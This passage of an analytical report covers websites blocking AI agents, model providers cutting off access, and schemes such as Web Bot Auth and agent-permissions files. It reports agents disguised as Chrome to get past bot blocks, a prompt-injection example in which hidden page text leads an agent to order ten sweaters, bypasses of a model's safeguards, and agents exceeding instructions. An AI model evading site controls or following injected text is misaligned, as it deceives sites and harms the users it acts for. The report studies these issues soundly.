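De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also measured directly whether shops and other merchants let agents in. They work for a Toronto company, Evolutionairy AI, and propose that merchants and payment processors use their measurements. They define three kinds of visitor:

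- **The declared bot** is a simple program that fetches pages. Its user-agent string gives its name and a link to its operator.
- **The declared headless browser** is a version of Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, that runs without a window. It adds the same name to its user-agent string and does nothing to hide that it is automated.
- **The user-present browser** runs on a person's own device. An AI assistant operates it while the person approves each step, and it sends the browser's ordinary user-agent string.

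The declared visitors never solved a puzzle or retried under another name. When a site refused them, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues recorded the refusal and moved on.

On 30 September 2026, the two declared visitors requested the home pages of 555 sites. The owners were merchants that either of two large payment processors had publicly named as clients. Neither visitor could read the home page at 105 sites, or 18.9%. The share varied greatly by type of business:

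| Sector | Home page unreadable to both |
|---|---|
| Sports and venues | 8.0% |
| Lodging and hospitality | 8.4% |
| Retail | 29.2% |
| Travel and mobility | 42.9% |

The travel figure is based on only 15 of 35 sites, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 28% to 59%. The retail figure is more reliable and matters more for a shopping agent.

At 76 of the 105 sites, both visitors got a refusal, a puzzle or an error. At the others, at least one visitor had a different problem, such as a timeout. Written rules explain very little of this, since only four of the 555 sites banned the visitors' requests in robots.txt. When a site turned a visitor away, its reply usually contained traces of a bot-management service, and one service accounted for 61 of the 119 sites that refused at least one visitor.

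The census can't show why a site refused a request. Its requests all came from one network location in Ontario, so a US shop that serves only US visitors would count as refusing agents. The census's visitors carried no cryptographic signature and weren't registered with any bot-management company, so some sites that refused them might admit a better-known agent. The census also covers only home pages, and a shop may restrict access to its checkout more tightly.

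The 18.9% figure applies only to agents that declare themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues deliberately sent no undeclared requests, so they have no comparable figure for agents posing as Chrome. They used the user-present browser only in a separate, closer look at four large merchants. An airline, a resort and a hotel had refused the declared visitors on their sales pages, but the user-present browser could read all three sites. This suggests that the declared visitors' names may have led to the refusals. However, the browser also ran on a person's own device with a person present, and any of these differences could explain why it got in.

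A further test of 330 merchants, nearly all retailers, checked a product page and the shop's policies as well as the home page. By the paper's figures, about a quarter of the planned checks on prices, terms and ordering failed because a declared visitor couldn't read the page, which is close to the refusal rate for retail home pages. Repeating those checks a day later changed only 1.5% of the results, so the refusals weren't just momentary faults.

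Failed purchases are a poor measure of blocking, because an agent can fail to buy from a shop that let it in. The declared bot could work out the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18 of the 330 merchants. An agent with a strict budget would therefore have to give up at many shops that had let it in, and its user might well assume that the shop had blocked it.

### Compliance figures from interested companies

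Companies that carry or monitor traffic for many websites see more requests than any researcher, but they also sell remedies for the problems they describe. Cloudflare, for instance, argues that websites bear nearly all of the 14 problems it attributes to AI agents (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Some of that rise could have come from new bans rather than a change in the bots' behaviour, because news sites were adding bans quickly over this period. If a bot requests the same thousand pages every day and the sites hosting half of those pages then ban it, 500 of its daily requests become violations.

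In August 2025 Cloudflare made its best-known accusation, that Perplexity was evading sites' blocks on its bots. It said its staff had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and banned all bots from them in robots.txt. When they asked Perplexity about the pages, its answers contained details that appeared nowhere else. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests came instead from a browser identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare put this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

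Perplexity replied that it fetches pages only when a user asks a question, which it doesn't regard as crawling. It said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers to many customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

The reply is a serious objection to the traffic estimate, since the visitor appears only as a Chrome browser and the site's operator has to guess who sent it. It is a weaker objection to the experiment, because Perplexity's answers described pages that every bot had been told not to access. On the experiment, the companies disagree mainly about whether robots.txt applies to a page that a user has asked for. Each company had a commercial interest in its position. Cloudflare had introduced a system for charging AI crawlers a month earlier, and Perplexity's product depends on reading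 other companies' pages.

Academics with less at stake compiled the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents based largely on what their developers publish. Most of the developers documented no practice of telling users or websites that the agent was an AI, and some designed their agents to get past bot checks by imitating people. The index would miss an agent that identifies itself if its developer had not documented this.

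### The blocks of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, people using new personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots began to complain that sites were blocking the agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length from The Verge's October report of the same title, which listed Yelp, Delta Air Lines, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab as companies that block agents. Amazon had already blocked Muse.

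Yelp told TechCrunch, for the article *The next hurdle for AI agents*, that it blocks agents unless their companies pay for its data licence. OpenAI had licensed Yelp's content in July.

It is less clear whether Delta deliberately blocks agents. The Verge reported that the airline was preventing them from booking tickets. But according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Engadget's reporting, Delta said only that it had no system for outside agents to book through, and didn't confirm that it was deliberately blocking any. United Airlines said on 11 November that it would block agents from booking for customers. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) gives the airline's reasons as data privacy and regulatory compliance.

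The banks gave security as their reason. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reported that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that letting any outside agent in would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected specifically to agents that use customers' shared passwords and read the screen to move money. According to InternetUA, he also warned that customers who hand over their passwords may be liable for what an agent does. That warning could deter customers from using agents even when the bank fails to detect them.

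Evidence of actual harm is thin. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. Agents also broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, and access terms alone do nothing to stop such intrusions.

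Only Schwab, of these companies, has given a count. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, quotes its chief executive, Rick Wurster, as saying that Schwab blocks a particular agent that might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. This is a tiny number for a company with tens of millions of accounts. Wurster takes it as a sign that few clients want to give agents their passwords. He may be right, but the count covers only the agents that Schwab recognised. An agent working in a client's own browser could log in without appearing in Wurster's daily report.

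The banks also had commercial reasons to keep agents out. Schwab's share price had fallen more than 6% in a single session on fear of Meta's Muse, and Schwab had just launched its own assistant, Charley. But the restrictions fit the security explanation fairly well. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab refused to let outside agents move money but still let authorised services read balances. Muse can read account data through Plaid, the data firm that JPMorgan moved from passwords to tokens. Banks that mainly wanted to stop Meta from advising their customers would have had more reason to block the data than the transfers.

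Other financial companies judged the risk differently from the banks. Robinhood lets customers connect outside agents that trade shares and make card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. Scalable Capital in Germany lets AI assistants prepare trades but requires the customer to approve them, and doesn't let the assistants make payments or withdraw money. Comparing fraud losses at Robinhood and JPMorgan in a year or two would give better evidence of the risk than either company's current opinion.

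### Deliberate and accidental blocks

A site can block an agent without intending to. Walmart is one of the retailers that agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, but its bot checks stopped Muse. Walmart said it hadn't built the checks to block the agent. The checks require visitors to prove they are human, so the companies' agreement had no effect until somebody also changed the settings.

A user's report that an agent failed on a website is weak evidence of a deliberate block unless the company confirms it. Users reported that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, and The Verge suggested that companies might be blocking agents quietly. But users would make the same complaints if a site had blocked agents by accident while tightening its defences against scrapers or stolen passwords.

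Some of the blocking in the merchant census was probably accidental. Twelve sites published llms.txt, a file meant to help language models find their way around a site, but neither declared visitor could read their home pages. Another 63 sites refused the request for robots.txt, which kept bots from reading the rules the sites expected them to follow. The most likely explanation is that one person wrote the file and another configured the bot protection.

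Chen and colleagues found that most refusals of bots acting for users came from sites that hadn't banned those bots in robots.txt. That also fits this explanation, though some of the sites were probably rejecting impostors. Accidental blocks seem to come mostly from detection software and seldom from robots.txt, since Mehri and colleagues looked for them there and found none.

Platforms can also mistakenly block a person's account. A man in South Carolina sued Meta after it disabled pages that he had connected to Meta's own agent. If his use of the agent led to the loss of the pages, then even using Meta's own product didn't protect him from its enforcement. Losing an account harms a customer much more than having to solve a puzzle at checkout, because the account may hold years of contacts and posts.

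Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). This is a good argument against accidental blocks, which benefit neither side. It is weaker against a bank, which would rather have the customer log in personally and can usually expect them to do so.

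### Whether declaring an agent gets it refused

Most measurable blocking falls on agents that identify themselves. The news sites that refused ClaudeBot blocked it by name. In Wang and colleagues' test, the only agent that Cloudflare fully blocked had probably identified itself. Muse had no user-agent name that a robots.txt file could list (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*), so Amazon had to block it by other means.

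It is not known whether agents that identify themselves account for most blocking. JPMorgan, Schwab and Amazon aimed their blocks at agents that logged in as customers. When a site stops an undeclared agent, it may record the refusal as suspected fraud or a failed CAPTCHA, in which case the refusal is missing from counts of blocked agents. No published count has run the obvious experiment, which is to send the same agent from the same computer to the same sites, sometimes with its name and sometimes without, and have a person make the same visits for comparison.

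Even a moderate difference would give operators a strong reason to hide their agents, because many tasks involve several sites. Suppose that a user wants the best price from five shops, and that each shop refuses a declared agent with a probability of 29.2%, the retail rate in the census. If the refusals are independent, the chance of getting into all five is

$$(1 - 0.292)^5 \approx 0.18$$

If an agent that posed as Chrome got into a hypothetical 95% of shops, its chance of getting into all five would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The user would see only that this assistant compared five prices and the one that declared itself compared three or four. An operator that declares its agent therefore has the worse product, unless enough sites reward it for declaring it.

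A large company can avoid some blocking by making agreements with retailers. Meta has arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. A small operator has little to offer such retailers and may never get a reply, so in practice it often has to choose between identifying its agent and being blocked, or disguising the agent to avoid detection.

Sites also lose information when operators disguise their agents as people. A shop that refuses every declared agent can't learn whether those agents buy more, return more or commit more fraud than its other customers. It still records purchases by undeclared agents, but as purchases by people.

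## What happens when a model provider withdraws access

An agent can hide from a shop's website by identifying itself as the Chrome browser, but it still has to send requests to its model provider at every step. If a user sends an agent to the websites of five shops and a bank, each company sees only the visit to its own site, while the provider handles requests from all six visits.

The provider can therefore act in ways that no single platform can. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange with Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, for dangerous cybersecurity work. If they block a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone or cancel one operator's key. Cancelling the key stops that operator's agents on every site at once, without any site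 having to recognise them.

The provider has incomplete information, though. An operator may send thousands of customers' requests under one key, so the provider knows the operator but not necessarily who gave the instruction. A request to make a bank transfer can also look the same whether it comes from the account holder or a thief. Investigating past conduct requires records, and Anthropic has agreed with some business customers to keep none. For Fable 5, Anthropic insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attacks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

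### Windsurf and OpenAI

Windsurf makes a coding tool in which an agent edits a programmer's files. In early June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity that Windsurf bought from it for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf then looked for capacity at other companies that host Claude and lowered the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro within the tool by a quarter. Free users could keep using Claude only if they supplied their own Anthropic keys.

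Those keys worked because Anthropic had cut off Windsurf but not its customers, who could still run the same agent in the same tool by paying Anthropic directly. The cutoff made Windsurf a worse product, but it didn't stop anyone from using Claude to write code.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude for business reasons, not because of misuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought Windsurf. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users could use the newer Claude Sonnet 4 without their own API key, ending a disruption of about six weeks.

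On 1 August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. It said that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while preparing to release GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that it had only been comparing models, which it called standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and its customers were unaffected because its products ran on its own models.

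### Subscriptions that powered OpenClaw

The disputes of early 2026 involved individual subscribers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run through chat services such as Telegram, using whichever model they connect to it. Many connected it to a model through a consumer subscription. When somebody logs in to a provider's own coding tool, the tool receives a digital credential that proves the login, and OpenClaw could use the same credential. Subscriptions were attractive because they cost the same every month, while API charges rise with use. VentureBeat (2026) reports that some people on Anthropic's plans, which cost $20 to $200 a month, were using hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of Claude.

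Google acted first. Around 12 February, people who had connected OpenClaw to Google's coding tool, Antigravity, began to lose access to the tool. Some of them paid $250 a month, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that they got no warning and saw no obvious way to appeal. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said a surge in use had slowed the service for everyone else, and that in many of the blocked accounts over 90% of the traffic came through outside tools. He also said the block affected only Antigravity, but some users said they had lost their whole Google account.

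PiunikaWeb reports that Google restored everyone's access on 27 February, after about two weeks. Google kept the ban on outside tools and told people who wanted to use them to get an API key. Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* lists using OpenClaw with a login for Gemini CLI, another of its coding tools, as possible grounds for closing an account.

Anthropic followed on 4 April, when it stopped letting its subscriptions cover OpenClaw and similar agents. Claude still worked in OpenClaw for anyone who paid by use, so nobody's agent had to stop, but running one could become much more expensive. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, written by a heavy user, calculates a cost of $25 to $50 a day and calls it unacceptable. That comes to $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, compared with $200 for the most expensive individual plan. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off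 from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the largest increases at 50 times what users had been paying.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that outside tools often failed to reuse text the model had already processed, so they cost Anthropic more to serve. This explanation is believable, since Anthropic was willing to sell the same agents access through the API. The change also favoured Claude Code, which subscribers could still use at the flat rate. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the change a betrayal of open-source developers.

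Anthropic has since changed its plans more than once. In May it announced that outside agents would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 from 15 June, but on that date it paused the plan. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), use through outside apps still counted towards ordinary subscription limits, and in October some plans also gained API credits. But as of November 2026, the legal terms for Claude Code forbid outside developers to route requests through their users' subscriptions, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. These two pages don't make clear whether people may run OpenClaw on their own subscriptions.

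Some subscribers threatened to leave for OpenAI, but nobody seems to have counted how many left, paid more or gave up their agents. The limits depended on how a user paid, not on what the agent did, so a subscriber whose agent sorted their own files lost the flat rate, while a spammer with an API key was unaffected.

### Bans by country, ownership and conduct

Anthropic refuses customers in some countries, including China. Companies from those countries had been getting around this through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The number of such subsidiaries in Singapore was growing, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries, wherever it operates.

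A company that lies about who it is can get past an ownership rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, then training their own models on the answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account on average, few enough that many of the accounts might have looked like ordinary customers. The accusation comes from a competitor, but if it is true, the regional ban failed to keep out three of the companies it was most obviously meant for.

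Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and banned accounts as it found them over about ten days. It could connect attacks that the separate targets would have thought were unrelated. But the hackers had already broken into a few of the organisations, and the bans couldn't undo that. Anthropic also had no way to stop the group from continuing with another company's model.

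### The suspension of Fable 5

A government order led to the fastest and broadest withdrawal so far. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

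Willison (2026) measured how long this took by running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 pm, and a minute later the script got an error recommending Opus 4.8. Anthropic had cut off this user a little over four and a half hours after receiving the order. An agent that relied on Fable 5 would have stopped at about the same time on every website it was using, whether or not the sites objected to it.

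The same message also shows that an operator could recover easily. Anthropic's other models were still available, so the operator could change the model's name in the program and send the next request to Opus 4.8. An agent would have failed for long only if nobody was watching it or if its task was too hard for the older model.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days later, with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Mythos 5 had returned earlier for over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The order also affected customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, and they waited slightly longer to regain access.

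The suspension probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government did restore access. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the case as the first in which a government intervention led to the general suspension of a model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

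Operators may have to enforce such orders too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls on any autonomous agent that passes prompts or data to a restricted model, because a foreign employee could reach the model through the agent. Operators would then have to know who uses their agents, which the model provider often can't see.

### Where the requests went

The suspension also gave a rare chance to look for substitution. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), on a personal website, used data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach hundreds of models with one account. These are some companies' shares of the text that users sent to models there:

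| Company | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |

The figures in *Quantitative Analysis* do not establish its conclusion that Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes the GLM models, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. MiniMax lost more than Anthropic, although nobody had suspended its models. Z.ai also released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, four days after the suspension, and it would probably have drawn users from other providers even without the suspension. The analysis wrongly gives Z.ai a starting share of zero, when its own daily figures imply a share between 1% and 2%.

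Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell only from about 6 trillion to 5.6 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a week, which was still above the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before it released Fable 5. Most of the people who lost Fable 5 may therefore have gone back to an older Claude model. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, and a company that had built its systems around Claude would probably have moved more slowly.

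Doubt about future access may also cause users to leave. On 12 July, when Fable 5 was available again but Anthropic planned to remove it from its subscription plans, Willison wrote that OpenAI was "winning users simply due to the uncertainty".

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a licence that lets anyone download and run them. Once an operator has a copy, Z.ai can't take it back. Few people own the computers to run a model of this size, so most operators will rent it from a hosting company, which sees each request and can cut off an operator's access. But several companies can host the same model, so a banned operator could move to another host without changing how its agent behaves.

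How much an operator gives up by switching depends on the task. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 did better than Claude Code at finding vulnerabilities. It also cites developers who built small programs with GLM-5.2 over a weekend and noticed nothing wrong, though others complained that it kept repeating itself without making progress. GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much per token as Fable 5, but it used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 needed 16,000, so the saving per task is smaller than the difference in token prices. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading ones. That could matter to a hacker looking for new vulnerabilities, but it probably makes little difference to an agent that buys sweaters or posts spam.

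Plenty of operators already use these models. In the week or so before GLM-5.2 came out, the four most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). OpenRouter's customers look for cheap models, so they aren't typical, but larger companies have also been choosing Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The Record's account of their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The spread of these models also means that more companies can keep their agents running if Anthropic or OpenAI closes their accounts.

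Given how open-weight models behaved in the copyright benchmark, a provider's ban for misuse could also push an operator to a model that refuses fewer requests, run by a host with weaker checks.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

In principle, a model provider is better placed than any platform to stop a harmful agent. But the Windsurf, OpenAI and OpenClaw cases are poor evidence that providers use this power to prevent harm. Anthropic and Google were protecting their business or their computing capacity, and neither acted because an agent had broken the rules of a shop or a bank. Amazon, for example, couldn't have relied on Perplexity's model provider to keep Comet out of its store unless that provider also had a reason to block it.

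Customers have little protection from mistakes. *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that several submissions of the official appeal form went unanswered. *Appeal for Account Suspension* denies any use of OpenClaw or other outside tools. Neither claim can be checked, and people who break the rules also deny it. According to Google's reply to Wilson0910 in *Antigravity service disabled*, the company eventually restored the accounts with an automated process, so it may never have established which bans were mistakes.

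Anthropic made much the same complaint about the government's order against Fable 5. It objected that the order came without details of the concern, and it called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own customers could reasonably ask for the same. Advance notice would have helped Windsurf and caused Anthropic little difficulty. Notice is harder to justify for a suspected hacker, who would use the time to copy data or open new accounts, so a quick suspension followed by a proper review makes more sense in that case.

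Providers also choose which misuse cases to publish. The commercial disputes became public because paying customers complained, but a fraudster who loses an account has good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders therefore hear mostly about misuse campaigns that a provider noticed and was willing to describe. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many harmful agents the provider missed, or how many banned customers soon resumed with a new account or another company's model.

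## Identification, licences and agreed access for agents

Most sites can either shut an agent out or let it do everything its user could do. Since 2025, engineers and companies have been building options in between that let a site admit an agent if it identifies itself, keeps to certain limits or pays. The evidence on these options is mostly specifications and company announcements, which describe how a system should work and who has joined it, but not how agents behave once it is running.

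### What a signature proves

Any program can call itself ChatGPT-User. Web Bot Auth backs up the name with a cryptographic signature, and Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, describes how it works:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs parts of the request with the private key. It attaches the signature, the address of the operator's website and a label for the key.
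3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature, which only somebody with the private key could have produced.
4. The site applies its own rule, which may be to admit the agent, charge it, slow it down or refuse it.

In Chowdhury's version, a signature expires within five minutes and includes a number that the site accepts only once, so an eavesdropper can't reuse the signature.

*AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) names OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard as early adopters of the method. On 1 September 2026, a working group of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted Web Bot Auth as a draft, a step towards making it a standard. Nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature.

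A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with the operator's key and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way, but not that the action is safe or that the user wanted it. Suppose a user sends OpenAI's agent to buy one sweater, and hidden text on the product page tricks it into ordering ten. Every request in that order would still carry a valid signature from chatgpt.com. A signature on an agent's stated purpose likewise proves who stated it, but not that it is true.

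A site also learns little from the signature of an operator it doesn't know. Anyone who owns a domain can publish a key, so a fraudster can get a signed identity for a few dollars. A signature becomes useful when the operator has a reputation to protect. OpenAI wouldn't risk the reputation of chatgpt.com for a small fraud, but a new, honest operator has no reputation yet, so a site may disregard its signature.

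Signing works best for cloud browsers, because the private key stays on the operator's servers. If Perplexity put its key in every copy of Comet, any user could extract it and sign other traffic as Perplexity. The browser could instead ask Perplexity's servers to sign each request, which would add some delay. Signatures are therefore hardest to add to agents that run in a customer's own browser, which are already the hardest to detect.

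### Vouching for an anonymous visitor

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent's operator but not the person using the agent. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, mainly carry information about the person instead. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a Cloudflare blog post by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, explains the idea. A site that knows a person from their logins or past purchases issues a token, which the person's agent shows to another site. The second site learns that the first vouches for the visitor, but not who the visitor is.

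Blind signatures are an established technique for anonymous tokens. The user's software disguises the token before the first site signs it, then removes the disguise. The signature is still valid, but the first site can't recognise the token, so the two sites can't identify the user by comparing records.

Anonymous tokens protect people whose agents visit dozens of sites a day, but they also make abuse hard to trace. If an agent with such a token places fraudulent orders at a ticket shop, the shop has no name to give a court and no account to close. It could stop accepting tokens from the site that vouched for the agent, but that would also block everyone else the site vouches for.

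The issuing site can limit the damage by capping the tokens each customer gets. If the cap is 20 a day and each token is good for one visit, a spammer who wants 20,000 visits a day needs a thousand customer accounts. The spammer then has to pay for each identity again, which is what makes rate limits work. But if a person can pass a token to an agent, they can presumably also sell it to a stranger, unless the design ties the token to a device. The issuing site also has little reason to be careful, because other sites suffer the abuse. Galilee and colleagues give no figures for PACT's use.

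Chowdhury proposes a middle option, in which the service where a user logs in gives the agent a delegation token. The token works for one operator on one site and carries a pseudonym that differs from site to site. A newspaper would learn that one of its subscribers had sent the agent, but not which one. The login service would know, so a court could presumably still find out.

| Credential | What the site learns | Whom it can cut off |
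|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The operator | All of the operator's agents |
| Private Access Control Token | Which site vouches for the visitor | Everyone that site vouches for |
| Delegation token | The operator and a pseudonym for the user | One pseudonymous user |
| Sign-in on the site's own page | The customer and the agent | One agent in one account |

### Files that govern particular actions

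Sites also need a way to tell identified agents what they may do. Marro and colleagues propose that sites do this with a file called agent-permissions.json, published at a fixed address like robots.txt. The file covers what an agent may do on a site's pages, while robots.txt covers which pages a bot may fetch. A travel site, for instance, could let agents check for available seats but require a person's approval before an agent pays.

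Suppose a shop is happy for agents to read its pages, up to ten a minute, but wants a person to confirm every purchase. Leaving out the file's required details about its version and author, the shop would write:

```json
{
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "follow_link",
      "selector": "*",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 60 }
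      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#place-order",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    }
  ]
}
```

The asterisk covers every link, and "#place-order" is the order button's name in the page's code. The agent's software reads the file first, counts the pages it opens, and stops to ask the user when it reaches the button. The shop would have lost the sale if it had blocked the agent, and unrestricted access would have let the agent buy without asking.

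A shop can check whether an agent keeps to a request limit by counting its requests, but it can't tell whether the user approved a click, because the click looks the same either way. To confirm approval, the shop has to get it directly from the user, as Shopify's merchants can by sending the buyer to the shop's own page.

The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as an instruction to add "_bot" to the username of any account the agent creates. Software can enforce the rules about links and buttons without involving the model, but the guidelines work only if the model follows them. In ScrapeBench, most models complied far more often when they were shown the text, which gives some reason for optimism about short, clear rules.

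Marro and colleagues "suspect that many agents would be compliant if given the opportunity", and their proposal depends on such compliance. They don't expect it to suit every site, particularly those that rely on advertising revenue. There seems to be no count of the sites or agents that use the file.

Chowdhury's terms.txt adds prices and a server that enforces them. In the sample file, search bots can read ordinary articles for free, collectors of training data are charged $0.002 per request, and a subscriber's agent is charged $0.01 per request in the premium section, which its operator or user pays. The server responds to each request by sending the page with a signed receipt, quoting a price, or refusing access.

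Chowdhury, an independent researcher, has built a prototype in about 600 lines of code. It added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A bigger limitation is that the server can't force anyone to sign. A bot that poses as Chrome can read whatever the site shows unsigned visitors. An agent can also sign a false statement of purpose, and the receipts would then only help the publisher prove it later.

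### Paid licences and open catalogues

The commercial arrangements are more developed than the permission files. Yelp's data licence, which OpenAI has bought, gives Yelp a named customer that it can bill, cut off or sue. This kind of licence suits large AI companies much better than people running agents at home, who are unlikely to negotiate a contract to look up a restaurant.

Charging per request would avoid the negotiation. Cloudflare has run such a system, Pay Per Crawl, as a private trial since July 2025. Chowdhury reports that a year later Cloudflare began moving towards paying publishers when their content appears in an answer, because the number of pages a bot fetches is a poor guide to the value of those pages.

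Another system, x402, built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, had processed more than 75 million transactions by December 2025, according to Srinivasan. That is the largest adoption figure for any of these schemes, but it includes all kinds of machine-to-machine payments, so it doesn't show how many websites let in agents that pay. Srinivasan also argues that the signature from a user's digital wallet shows that the user authorised the agent, but if the agent holds the wallet's key, the signature shows only that the payment came from the wallet.

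Shopify, by contrast, has made access free. It launched the Universal Commerce Protocol with Google in January 2026 (Shopify, 2026) and later said the protocol was on by default for its merchants. In the spring it stopped requiring developers to apply for approval (Shopify, 2026). Developers now register an agent's profile and can build everything from product search to checkout. The search covers hundreds of millions of listings, according to Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP*. Shopify also said developers would soon earn money from the sales their agents bring in.

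The shops also give agents directions. SFMOMA Museum Store's *Agent Instructions*, a page on the San Francisco museum's online shop, tells agents to prefer Shopify's official shopping tool to scraping. The reasons it gives are speed, reliability and the buyer's approval of every payment.

Yelp and Shopify probably differ on agent access because agents take different things from them. Yelp's reviews are its product, and a user whose agent reads them may have no reason to visit the site. A museum shop on Shopify gives away the description of a mug in the hope of selling the mug.

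Meta's agreements with individual retailers specify which agents may access a site but not how its server recognises them, so Walmart's bot checks could still block Muse.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

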